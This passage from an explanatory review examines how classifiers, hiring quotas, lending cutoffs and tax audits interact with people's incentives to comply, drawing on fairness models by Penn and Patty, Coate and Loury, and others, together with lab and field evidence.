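Setting one group's stakes to zero is a strange solution, because there is then no reason to classify that group. It can also have the bad outcome of making the groups equal by leading everyone to cheat. This would happen in the tax example, where nobody reports honestly without an incentive, so the published formula would set both groups' fines to zero.

Penn and Patty note at the end of their proof that the designer can give group X any positive stakes and adjust group Y's accordingly. The next table applies this to their first example, assuming a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3.

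| Stakes for X | Stakes for Y | Compliance in X | Compliance in Y | Compliers among favourable decisions (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 73%, 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% | 93%, 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 84% | 84% | 93%, 93% |
| 4 | 6 | 98% | 98% | 99%, 99% |

Group Y's stakes must always be 2 higher than the other group's, but this difference becomes proportionally smaller as both rise. Stakes of 2 and 4 satisfy the same three criteria as the published solution, with much higher compliance.

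### What unequal stakes mean for the people involved

In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn prove that when people's payoffs do not depend on their group, error rates are balanced exactly when nobody would prefer to be judged as a member of another group. This equivalence fails when the stakes differ between groups. If the stakes are 2 in group X and 4 in group Y, someone whose cost of complying is 1.5 would comply in group Y but not in group X, even though the error rates are the same. This person would prefer to be in group Y if the stakes are rewards, because the reward is larger there, but in group X if they are fines.

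A reward of 4 and a fine of 4 are equivalent in the model because they have the same effect on behaviour, but they are very different for the people in group Y. With a true positive rate of 0.8, a complier would on average gain 3.2 from the reward and lose 0.8 from the fine. Penn and Patty leave open how designers should divide stakes between rewards and penalties, but this may be the most important choice for a disadvantaged group.

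They compare unequal stakes to means-tested benefits and income-scaled fines, which also attach different consequences to the same decision. The comparison with fines is only partly apt, because an income-scaled fine takes more money from a rich person than from a poor one so that it hurts both about equally. The model measures stakes by how much better or worse off a person is, so income scaling can make stakes more equal, while the construction raises them for the group with higher costs. If the self-employed were poorer than employees, income scaling would lower their fines and the construction would raise them.

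Speed cameras in Chicago show how unattractive this could be. Patty and Penn cite a ProPublica investigation which found that, in 2020, the ticketing rate for households in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white areas. They see little reason to think the cameras distinguish between drivers by race, and suggest that differences in speed limits and driving conditions may explain the gap. If drivers in some areas find it harder to keep to the limit, the construction would equalise speeding by charging them higher fines. Redesigning the roads would lower the cost of complying and could keep the fines equal. Penn and Patty acknowledge that changing costs differs from changing stakes, and they expect changing costs to be harder, partly because a designer may be unable to observe them.

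### Discrimination that the statistical tests miss

Statistical tests can also miss discrimination in the rule itself. In an extreme case from Patty and Penn, nobody in group X would comply without an incentive and everyone in group Y would. A rule that refuses all of group X and approves all of group Y, whatever their signals, then makes no mistakes, so it passes both tests.

This rule, like an authority that audits everybody, is accurate about group X partly because it gives its members no reason to comply. Many of them might comply if doing so improved their chances. The rule has refused no compliers in group X, so an auditor who looked only at past decisions would not find any.

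This example requires every member of each group to behave the same way, so a real rule is unlikely to match it exactly. An auditor could also catch the problem by submitting a test application with the signal of a typical complier, which the rule would refuse for group X and approve for group Y. A complier's chance of approval is therefore 0% in group X and 100% in group Y, even though the records contain no compliers from group X.

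Another of Patty and Penn's examples is less extreme because both groups comply. The cost of complying runs from 0 to 1 in group X and from 0 to 2 in group Y, signals are perfect, and a favourable decision is worth 2. The rule approves every complier in group Y but only a random half of those in group X, and refuses all non-compliers. Everyone complies, since a 50% chance of approval is worth 1, the highest cost in group X. The groups therefore have equal compliance rates, and favourable decisions go only to compliers in both. But error-rate balance fails, because the rule refuses half the compliers in group X and none in group Y. The designer has used group X's lower costs to get full compliance from it with half the chance of approval.

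Unequal stakes could hide discrimination even from someone who checks both criteria properly. After the second step in the tax example, the two groups have identical error rates, compliance rates and predictive values, so only a comparison of the fines would show that the self-employed pay twice as much.

### Would the law allow it?

US employment law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, deciding on the basis of a trait such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, where a rule leads to worse outcomes for one group. Patty and Penn wrote in 2022 that disparate treatment is illegal, while disparate impact is legal if it results from something closely enough related to job performance. They add that removing one can make the other worse.

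The Supreme Court considered such a conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because it feared a disparate-impact claim if it promoted no Black firefighters. Twenty firefighters, 19 of them white and one Hispanic, objected that this was disparate treatment. The Court ruled for them because it did not accept that the city would have been liable for disparate impact.

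Both steps of Penn and Patty's construction use group membership, the first to decide how much to randomise and the second to set the stakes. If the groups are races or sexes, an employer who followed it could face a disparate-treatment claim, and under *Ricci* a worry about unequal results would probably not be a sufficient defence. Penn and Patty cite an earlier Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which requires a justification for neutral rules with a disparate impact. They do not claim that unequal stakes are the right remedy. The construction is easier to defend for groups such as employees and the self-employed, since governments often set different rules for different kinds of income.

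### Which uses of risk scores fit the model?

The construction offers little help with the original COMPAS dispute, because Penn and Patty's model excludes past criminal history, which cannot respond to incentives. At a bail hearing, the judge uses a score that reflects the defendant's past, and the defendant reoffends or doesn't after the decision. This later behaviour cannot change the score the judge has already used, so the score gives the defendant no reason to behave better after the hearing. The same is true of scores used in sentencing. In these cases the designer cannot use incentives to equalise the rates, and the theorem applies in full.

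People might avoid crime now to keep their scores low at some future hearing, but they would have to know how the scores work and expect to be arrested again. The model fits repeated assessments better. US federal courts use a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to supervise people after conviction. If officers regularly reassessed people and relaxed supervision when their scores improved, people would have a reason to change their conduct between assessments. Even then, their conduct could not change the parts of a score that depend on old convictions.

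Chouldechova points out that a higher-risk label can also be a benefit, because some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. If the label led to a place in a treatment programme that people wanted, and recent good conduct lowered the score, behaving well would reduce their chance of getting a place.

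## Do fairness interventions help or backfire once behaviour adjusts?

Penn and Patty's way of satisfying several fairness criteria at once requires control over both the decision rule and the stakes, which few regulators have. A hiring quota only requires the regulator to count how many people from each group get the job, while employers keep their own tests and interviews.

Coate and Loury study a quota that requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. They mainly ask whether the quota could be temporary. If it raises employers' low expectations of a group, the government can later withdraw it and the group will keep its gains. If expectations stay low, the gains last only as long as the quota does.

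### When a quota ends a stereotype

Employers can meet the quota by lowering the cutoff for one group, raising it for the other, or both. Workers then respond to the new cutoffs. Let H(s) be the share of a group that gets the job once its members have responded to a cutoff of s. The quota requires

H(cutoff for group 1) = H(cutoff for group 2).

A higher cutoff makes the job harder to get, which lowers H, but it can also lead more people to qualify, which raises H. If the first effect is always larger, H always falls as the cutoff rises, so the two groups can have the same H only if they face the same cutoff. They then have the same incentive and comply at the same rate, so employers have no reason to treat them differently.

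The earlier hiring example, with one group at 67% compliance and an identical group trapped at 2%, meets this condition. Suppose the trapped group makes up 10% of applicants. To meet the quota, employers raise the larger group's cutoff from −0.2 to 0.02 and cut the trapped group's from 4.25 to about −0.6, so that 72% of each group gets the job. Although the trapped group now faces the lower cutoff, its members have far more reason to comply than when employers rejected almost everyone. If a quarter of the group reconsiders each round, compliance rises from 2% to 12%, then 18%, then 23%. By then it has passed the tipping point, so the government could withdraw the quota and compliance would keep rising to the high state.

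In this case the quota guarantees that the groups end up in the same state, but that state may be a bad one. If the trapped group made up 90% of applicants, employers would do best to meet the quota by hiring almost nobody from either group, and both would end up in the low state. Coate and Loury acknowledge that a quota may worsen employers' view of one group instead of improving their view of the other.

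### When a quota lowers the bar too far

A quota can fail in a different way when the test is more accurate. The next example has the same structure as one of Coate and Loury's, but the numbers are invented.

A test of workers has three possible results: pass, fail or unclear. Among qualified workers, 60% pass and 40% get an unclear result. Among unqualified workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. The job is worth 1,000 to every worker, and the cost of qualifying varies across workers, spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. Employers lose four times as much from an unqualified worker as they gain from a qualified one, so they accept workers with unclear results only if at least 80% of those workers are qualified.

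Employers can hold different beliefs about two identical groups and be right about both. If they reject unclear results from a group, qualifying is worth 600, so 60% of the group qualifies. Only 75% of unclear results then come from qualified people, which is too few for employers to accept them. If employers accept unclear results, qualifying is worth 800, so 80% of the group qualifies and 89% of unclear results come from qualified people, which is enough.

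Suppose employers hold the lower belief about a group that makes up 5% of workers. They give the job to 84% of the larger group, so the quota requires the same rate for the smaller group. Employers lose the least by accepting everyone in the smaller group with an unclear result, plus half of those who fail. This makes qualifying less worthwhile, so fewer people do it, and employers have to accept even more people who fail. The smaller group's qualification rate falls from 60% to 40%, then 27%, then 22%, and settles at 20%.

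| | Qualified | Chance of the job if qualified | Chance of the job if unqualified | Share with the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group, before the quota | 60% | 60% | 0% | 36% |
| Smaller group, under the quota | 20% | 100% | 80% | 84% |
| Larger group, before and after | 80% | 100% | 20% | 84% |

Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*. Employers still believe the smaller group is less qualified, and they are right, because the low bar gives its members little reason to qualify. There is also an equilibrium in which 80% of both groups qualify, but it is unstable.

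The smaller group still gains from the quota in the short run. Its members' average payoff, after the cost of qualifying, rises from 180 to 820. The quota hurts employers, who have to hire many unqualified people, and it hurts the group's future prospects. If the government withdrew the quota, employers would go back to hiring only people who pass, and the share of the group with the job would settle at 36% again.

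This outcome also requires the disadvantaged group to be small. If it made up more than 10% of workers in the example, employers would lose less by first rejecting some workers with unclear results in the larger group. Coate and Loury suggest, as a rough guide, that a quota will end stereotypes if the test is fairly uninformative, or if qualifying is a poor investment for the average worker even when incentives are strongest.

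Both results depend partly on which cutoff creates the strongest incentive. In the first example, that cutoff is 0.5. The trapped group's cutoff started far above 0.5, so a large reduction strengthened incentives even though the new cutoff was slightly too low. In the second, accepting unclear results already creates the strongest incentive, so any further leniency weakens it.

Coate and Loury consider a case where acquiring skills costs one group more than the other and employers judge both groups correctly. They show that a modest hiring preference for the higher-cost group widens the skill gap if both groups' hiring cutoffs are already below the level that creates the strongest incentive to acquire skills, and narrows it if both are above that level.

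Paying employers for each person they hire from a disadvantaged group has a similar weakness, because a large payment can also lead them to lower the cutoff too far. Coate and Loury generally prefer to pay the workers who get the job, because this strengthens the incentive to qualify at any given cutoff. In laboratory experiments, however, paying firms to hire workers from the disadvantaged group practically eliminated discrimination (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018, *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*).

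### Regulating an algorithm's beliefs

Requiring employers to treat equal test scores equally would avoid the patronizing equilibrium, but Coate and Loury set this option aside because a regulator cannot see everything an employer sees. Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, argues that machine learning changes this because a regulator can inspect an algorithm's estimates, unlike a manager's impressions, and can therefore set rules for how employers use those estimates.

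In the hiring example, software would estimate that an applicant with a signal of 1 has a 77% chance of having complied if they belong to the high-state group, and a 4% chance if they belong to the trapped group. Zhu proposes a rule called *common identity*, under which the employer must give both applicants the same score, a weighted average of the two estimates:

score = w₁ × estimate for a member of group 1 + w₂ × estimate for a member of group 2.

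With equal weights, both applicants score about 40%. A stronger signal raises the estimate in each group, so it also raises the average. A single cutoff for the score is therefore equivalent to a single cutoff for the signal, and it gives both groups the same incentive. Zhu proves that in Coate and Loury's model, the only equilibria left under this rule are those in which both groups face the same standard, although both groups can still end up in the low state, as under any shared cutoff.

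Deleting group membership from the data fails if other features reveal the group. Suppose 90% of the people in one postcode belong to the high-state group and 90% of those in another belong to the trapped group. Without data on group membership, the software would estimate a 72% chance of compliance for an applicant with a signal of 1 from the first postcode, and 14% for one from the second. Under common identity both would score 40%, because the weights do not change with the postcode. The software therefore needs data on group membership to treat the two groups alike.

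The rule works only if employers decide by the score. If someone can override the score after an interview, the old expectations could return. The basic model also assumes that a given set of features is equally strong evidence of qualification in both groups. Zhu relaxes this assumption by allowing for mislabelled outcomes, unrepresentative samples and features that make one group look worse than it is. The rule still works to a significant extent under these conditions.

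### When only some employers take part

The analyses of quotas and common identity both assume that every employer follows the rule. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton) simulates what happens when only some do. Fifty employers each hire 10 people per round, and members of the disadvantaged group have slightly lower scores on average. Employers who adopt the rule reserve a share of jobs for that group, while the rest hire whoever scores highest. Applicants learn which kind of employer is more likely to hire people from their group and apply to that kind more often.

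The benefits depend on how adopters set the share of jobs that goes to the disadvantaged group. Suppose the group makes up a quarter of all applicants, and adopters give it a quarter of their jobs. The first 80% of employers to adopt the rule then achieve only about half of the possible progress towards equal hiring rates. Members of the group move towards the adopters, where they compete for a fixed share of the jobs, and the other employers hire fewer of them.

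If each adopter instead matches the mix of people who apply to it, the groups reach equal hiring rates once about 30% of employers have joined. But by then, nobody from the disadvantaged group applies to the other employers, so the market is segregated despite the equal hiring rates.

Auditors could also misjudge individual employers. When adopters match the overall share, applicants keep switching until each group's chance of a job is the same at both kinds of employer. An auditor who compared only these chances might conclude that adopters and non-adopters behave alike. Dai and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should look at an employer's competitors and at who applies to each of them. They describe their simulation as a simple illustration rather than a realistic picture of a labour market.

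### How a loan can hurt a borrower

In lending, a lower cutoff can cause harm even if it doesn't change how much effort people make. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans change people's credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged.

People in this model don't choose whether to comply. A person's credit score fixes their chance of repaying, and scores change only as a result of the bank's decisions. The compliance formula therefore doesn't apply to this model or to the other lending models in this section.

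Suppose the bank earns 1 on a loan that is repaid and loses 5 on a default. It breaks even if the borrower has an 83% chance of repaying. Repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repaying is above 67%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 30 have 50% and 30 have 30%.

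| Lowest chance of repaying that the bank accepts | Share of the group that gets a loan | Bank's profit | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 8 | +10.5 |
| 75% | 40% | −2 | +14.3 |
| 50% | 70% | −62 | +3.0 |
| 30% | 100% | −158 | −21.8 |

A bank that wants profit chooses the policy in the first row. Lending to people with a 75% chance of repaying costs the bank money but helps the group. If the bank relaxes its standard further, the group gains less than it would under the first row's policy, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. In the last row, the group's average score falls, which they call *active harm*.

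Liu and colleagues analyse two fairness criteria. One requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The other, *equality of opportunity*, requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay, so it equalises only the true positive rate. Either criterion can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In some cases, equal lending rates lower the score but equality of opportunity does not. Under a mild assumption, a bank that maximises profit without either criterion never lowers it.

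Even so, the profit-seeking bank in the example refuses people with a 75% chance of repaying, whom a loan would help on average. If a bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, it will lend too little, and Liu and colleagues show that the fairness criteria then cause harm in fewer cases. They also suggest that the bank could directly maximise the group's average score while limiting its loss of profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers.

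### When a fairer policy is better for the lender too

In the table, helping the group costs the bank money, but the table covers only one round of loans. Valdrighi and colleagues adapt the same model to study what happens when borrowers return. They vary the weight a lender puts on fairness from 0 to 1 and use old data to find the best policy for each weight. They then evaluate each policy on the population it produces, to see whether a fairer policy can improve either the lender's outcome or fairness without worsening the other.

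The crucial case is an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point. With the numbers above, this applicant has an 83% chance of repaying, so the first loan makes no profit on average. Suppose that repaying would raise the chance of repaying a second loan to 90%. The second loan would then earn the bank 0.4 on average. If the applicant defaults, the bank can refuse the second loan and lose nothing more. Five times in six the applicant repays, so the first loan is worth about 0.33 to the bank in future profit. In general, the future gain is

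loss from a default × (chance of repaying after a successful loan − break-even chance).

When repaying a loan makes a borrower more reliable, lowering the cutoff slightly brings the lender a real gain later. It costs the lender almost nothing today because the extra applicants are so close to the break-even point. A lender that gives fairness little or no weight therefore sets a cutoff that is too strict even for its own long-term interest.

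Whether a fairness rule corrects this depends on how it defines fairness. A *Rawlsian* rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, aims to improve the worst-off group's position and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. The condition at the break-even point is enough for such a rule when unfairness is measured by rejection rates. An *egalitarian* rule aims to make the groups equal, which it can also do by rejecting more people from the better-off group. It therefore benefits the lender only if the gain from the disadvantaged group outweighs the loss from the other group and the disadvantaged group does not end up ahead.

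Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 loan applicants using US credit scores for white and Black borrowers. Repaying raised a score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being refused lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian rule, a moderate weight on fairness lowered the cutoff for Black applicants, hardly changed it for white applicants, and improved the lender's later results. The egalitarian rule raised the cutoff for white applicants from about 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4. Because white borrowers made up 88% of the data, the lender lost more on them under this rule than it gained on Black borrowers, and it did best by giving fairness no weight.

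The benefit also depends on how much a successful loan helps. For the Rawlsian rule, the table shows the smallest weight on fairness at which no fairer policy does better in this way.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight on fairness | Cutoff for Black applicants (about 655 at zero weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

These results measure unfairness by rejection rates, so a loan counts as a benefit even when the borrower defaults. If the lender's break-even point is above the borrower's, as it is in the example, a small reduction in the cutoff can help both sides, but a larger one may not.

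### Accuracy that comes from defaults

A lender that wants accurate predictions may even benefit when its loans make people less creditworthy. Suppose applicants have a 50% chance of repaying a loan. Repaying leaves their chance of repaying a future loan unchanged, while defaulting cuts it to 20%. If the lender rejects these applicants, it will be wrong half the time, both now and later. If it accepts them, half will default, and it can reject those people later with only a 20% chance of being wrong. The average later error therefore falls from 50% to 35%, although half the applicants have become less creditworthy and none have become more so.

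Valdrighi and colleagues found the same pattern in the credit data when they assumed that scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants became less qualified, yet the lender's later accuracy improved. A lender that counted only profits and losses on loans never gained from the change. The result again depends on the designer's goal, as it did when the most accurate rule discouraged compliance, but here the accuracy comes from defaults instead of weaker incentives.

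The analysis covers only one round of changes, and a lender can find the right policy in advance only if it knows how loans affect people. Learning this from experience could mean making loans that the lender expects to hurt borrowers.

### Simulating decades of decisions

*Reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward over many decisions, seems well suited to policies with delayed effects. Valdrighi and colleagues review this work and report, as a central finding, that a policy can be fair in every round but unfair over the whole period. They also note that the learning methods need either a known model of how people respond or random experiments, which may be unethical. Few people would accept random bail decisions, for example.

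A simulator avoids the ethical problem. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents one for lending, with 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting wealth comes from a public income dataset. Each person has a fixed loan size and a fixed chance of default, which the lender cannot see. Borrowers become wealthier if they repay, and their wealth stays the same if they default. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had more approvals, so a group that keeps getting refused gradually stops applying.

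Palit and colleagues compared a standard learning method with one that accounts for how its policy changes who applies. The standard method ended up approving almost everybody and earned much less than the other method, except when the goal was to equalise the groups' wealth. The table shows results for the second method, averaged over ten runs.

| Lender's goal besides profit | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap between men and women | Growth of men's wealth relative to women's |
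|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Equalise true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Equalise wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 times |
| Raise the poorer group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.1 times |
| Raise both groups' total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 times |

Equalising wealth almost closed the gap between men and women and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. Equalising true positive rates kept nearly all the profit but hardly reduced the gap. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, and the requirement then stopped affecting its decisions. But men started out wealthier and applied more, and they eventually received four times as many loans per person as women.

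The equal-opportunity goals also changed who applied. They protected creditworthy women who applied, but fewer and fewer of these women did. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5% to 7%. That share then fell to 1.8% when the lender tried to equalise true positive rates, while the share of men kept rising. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan under the three versions of equal opportunity that Palit and colleagues tried, whereas almost everyone got one at some point when the lender tried to equalise wealth.

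Palit and colleagues tested three goals about outcomes, and only a direct penalty on the gap between women and men worked well. The other two made women's wealth grow seven to ten times as fast as men's and left a larger gap than profit-seeking did. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that long-term fairness requires a goal about outcomes instead of decisions.

The simulator also leaves out the harm that Liu and colleagues describe. In it, a default costs the lender money but does not reduce the borrower's wealth, so generous lending can never hurt the people who get loans. If defaults hurt borrowers too, the outcome goal might look less attractive, or the lender might have to choose borrowers more carefully. The finding that women stop applying also depends on the assumed link between wealth, past approvals and applications.

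### What each intervention changes

These interventions act at different points in the loop between the classifier and behaviour. The table also includes the subsidies and group-specific stakes from earlier sections.

| What changes | Examples | When it helps | When it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision rule | Quotas, shared or separate cutoffs, easier lending | The cutoff is so strict that complying hardly improves a person's chances, or a loan would help most of the people newly approved | The cutoff is already lenient, or many of the people newly approved would default |
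| The beliefs behind the rule | Common identity | Similar groups face different standards because of different expectations, and software makes the decision | The shared standard traps both groups, or people can override the score |
| The stakes | Payments to workers who get the job, larger rewards or fines for one group | Complying already improves a person's chances | Larger fines also fall on compliers whom the rule misjudges |
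| The cost of complying | Training subsidies, simpler record-keeping | One group finds it harder to comply, or a group needs a temporary push past a tipping point | The money pays for manipulation, or the designer responds with a stricter rule |

A regulator first needs to know whether complying makes a difference to a person's chances. The stakes only multiply this difference (the incentive gap), so raising them does nothing if it is zero. Coate and Loury describe a group from which employers promote nobody. No reward for promotion can persuade its members to train. Paying employers enough to promote unqualified workers would lead them to promote everyone, so training would still be pointless. Coate and Loury conclude that a quota seems to be the only way to make progress in that case, even though it can also lead to a patronizing equilibrium.

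If the gap is already wide, changing the rule is more likely to weaken incentives, and making it easier to comply is usually safer. In the tax example, simpler record-keeping would help more self-employed people report honestly under the lenient rule without changing anyone's risk of an audit. For lending, the regulator also needs to know what happens to borrowers who default, because a policy that gives people a good reason to become creditworthy can still harm those who receive a loan too early.

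## Do people respond this way, and how could one tell in a deployed system?

How well these interventions work depends on how strongly people respond to a classifier, and most of the models so far use an assumed response rather than a measured one. Researchers have observed how people respond to employers, managers, admissions rules and tax audits. In most cases a person made the decisions, so the studies provide more evidence about the reasoning behind the models than about deployed algorithms.

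### Hiring games in the laboratory

*Discrimination*, a survey of experiments by Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005), describes a game based on Coate and Loury's hiring model. People played both the workers and the employers, with no algorithm involved. In each round, a worker labelled Green or Purple saw a random cost of investing in a skill and decided whether to invest. The employer then saw the worker's colour and a test result, and decided whether to hire. The result was more likely to be good if the worker had invested.

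For the first ten rounds, investing cost Green workers up to 50 cents and Purple workers between 50 cents and a dollar, a difference the participants did not know about. After that, costs for both colours ranged from zero to a dollar.

In one session the early disadvantage lasted. Green workers kept investing more, and four of the six employers favoured them when test results were bad or mixed. In another session the groups swapped places. The new costs looked low to Purple workers and high to Green ones, so Purple workers invested more, and employers hired them more often for the rest of the game. A classroom version produced the same reversal. Identical groups can therefore end up unequal when real people play, but Vecon Lab's *Statistical Discrimination*, an introduction to an online version for teachers, says that games with no colour effect are also common.

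Dianat and colleagues created the inequality more reliably, in 15 sessions with 268 participants. They also gave Purple workers a higher cost at first and then made the costs equal. In the third stage, they subsidized firms for hiring Purple workers, and in the fourth they ended the subsidy. The table shows the sessions with a moderate subsidy.

| Stage (ten rounds each) | Green workers who invested | Purple workers who invested | Firms' hiring rate for Green workers | Firms' hiring rate for Purple workers |
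|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost for Purple workers | 90% | 7% | 91% | 14% |
| Equal costs | 86% | 50% | 89% | 52% |
| Equal costs and a hiring subsidy | 76% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Equal costs, subsidy removed | 80% | 48% | 72% | 42% |

People responded to costs: Purple workers' investment rose from 7% to 50% when their costs fell. But a 36-percentage-point gap remained between the groups, which now differed only in their history. The subsidy closed most of the gap, but the gap returned when the subsidy ended. Even a subsidy so large that firms always gained by hiring Purple workers had no lasting effect.

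A moderate subsidy that ran for twenty rounds did somewhat better. After it ended, 67% of Purple workers and 80% of Green workers invested, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the investment gap in those sessions was already small before the subsidy, so this is weak evidence that longer programmes have lasting effects.

The researchers also asked firms how likely they thought each worker was to have invested. These beliefs changed slowly. Firms' beliefs would have justified hiring a Purple worker without the subsidy in only 42% of cases during the short moderate subsidy, compared with 67% during the long one. The basic theory of performative prediction does not include such memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in this theory, a population responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed.

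The experiment does not test the compliance formula, though. Firms saw no test result, so investing did not change a worker's chance of being hired, and the incentive gap was zero. Workers still had a reason to invest because the job paid more to those with the skill. Investing was worthwhile if they had at least a two-thirds chance of being hired, so easier hiring always strengthened the incentive.

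Where hiring depends on a signal, easier hiring can instead lead workers to invest less, as Coate and Loury warned. Dianat and colleagues describe such an experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, in which workers invested significantly more after an affirmative-action policy ended than while it was in force. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, a computer played the firms, so participants faced an automated rule. They invested more than the theory predicted.

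### Supermarkets, schools and a mathematics contest

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets over 4,371 working days. Software scheduled the cashiers' shifts to match expected demand but did not judge their work, so which manager a cashier worked with on a given day was close to random. The researchers measured managers' bias by testing how readily they associated North African names with poor work, then compared how minority and majority cashiers performed under different managers.

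When a manager was one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by about one percentage point relative to majority cashiers', compared with an average absence rate of 1.6%. They also scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took about 1.2 seconds longer between customers. The researchers estimate that manager bias reduced minority cashiers' earnings by 2.5%, because the store paid them by the hour and they spent less time at work.

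Overall, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. On days with unbiased managers, however, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers than majority cashiers. An algorithm trained on the store's accurate records would predict equal productivity for the two groups, and its predictions would not reveal that some managers were lowering minority cashiers' performance.

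Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. In a later survey, which half of the workers answered, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and they did not report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse registers. The study is good evidence that a decision-maker can change the performance it measures, but the likely cause is not the one in the compliance formula, since the cashiers were probably not calculating that good work would go unrewarded.

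Evidence from schools fits the incentive explanation more closely. In 2003, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Grutter v. Bollinger* overturned bans on race-based affirmative action in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, used the change to study pupils who had not yet applied to college. Racial gaps in SAT scores, grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Average SAT scores rose for both white and minority students, so Akhtari and colleagues attribute the narrower gaps to improvement among minority students.

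The improvements were concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, among students for whom the policy made effort most worthwhile. If the policy had simply encouraged everyone, the gains would probably have been more widespread. This evidence comes from a change in colleges' admissions preferences rather than an algorithm, and other changes in the three states could have contributed to the gains.

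Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, tested a quota in a randomised experiment. They paid students according to their rank in a mathematics exam and tracked how much they practised on a website. The students came from two neighbouring school years, and the younger ones, who had a year less of mathematics, served as the disadvantaged group. Some students competed for prizes against both years, while others competed under a quota that reserved a proportional share of the prizes for the younger year.

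The quota increased study effort and exam performance for most of the younger students but lowered the performance of the most able. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2020) had derived this pattern from theory in *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*. Younger students who had little hope of beating older ones gained a realistic chance of a good prize, while the best younger students faced weaker rivals and had less need to work hard. A preference can therefore strengthen incentives for some members of a group and weaken them for others, which a group average would hide. The contest ranked students by their scores, so it tests how people respond to competition, not to a classifier's errors.

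### What tax audits show

Tax audits come closest to the running example. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues report a field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority audited a random half of them, and the following year it sent some taxpayers letters warning of a possible audit. Both the audits and the letters increased self-reported income, and the letters had more effect when they put the chance of an audit at 100% rather than 50%.

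Neither had any effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority. Almost nobody was hiding such income, because the authority would have noticed. The compliance formula predicts this when the signal is nearly perfect. Audits were assigned at random, so the experiment shows that people respond to the risk of an audit, but not how they respond to an algorithm that selects some groups more than others.

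People may also learn about the rule from an audit. Beer, Kasper and colleagues studied self-employed Americans in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (2020). Those who owed more tax after an audit later reported more income, while those whose audit found nothing reported less. Some of the second group may have been honest people who concluded that honesty did not protect them from audits. Others may have been cheats who learned that auditors could miss what they were hiding.

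*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, is the best-known study of an algorithm in use. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

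In the researchers' simulations, audit rates for Black taxpayers also depended on the designer's goal. Choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax did not raise those rates, but choosing them to minimise the number that found nothing tended to.

The study measures whom the IRS selected for audit, not how taxpayers responded, and audit rates alone do not show the incentive to be honest. Suppose a new rule raises a group's audit rate from 1% to 3% for honest and dishonest people alike. The incentive gap is zero before and after, because both face the same rate. If the rule instead raises the rate only for dishonest people, the group has more reason to be honest. Measuring the incentive would require separate audit rates for honest and dishonest taxpayers in each group.

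### Do people know the rule they face?

People can respond only to the rule they believe they face. Dianat and colleagues found that 85% of the 8,880 choices in their experiment were the best response to the participant's own stated beliefs. Only 73% were the best response to the record of past play on the screen, partly because that record included earlier stages with different payoffs.

Participants also had trouble predicting one another. With the largest subsidy, a firm gained by hiring a Purple worker whether or not the worker had invested, and firms hired them 86% of the time. A Purple worker who foresaw this would have invested, but only 69% did.

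Cotton and colleagues report more favourable evidence from the mathematics contest, where pupils aged roughly ten to fourteen responded to the quota much as sophisticated strategic players would. But the contest's rules were short and public, and an exam rank is easy to understand. A credit score or a secret audit rule is much harder to learn about, and each person may face only a few decisions.

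The compliance formula can allow for this by replacing the true incentive gap with the one people perceive:

compliance rate = F(stakes × perceived incentive gap).

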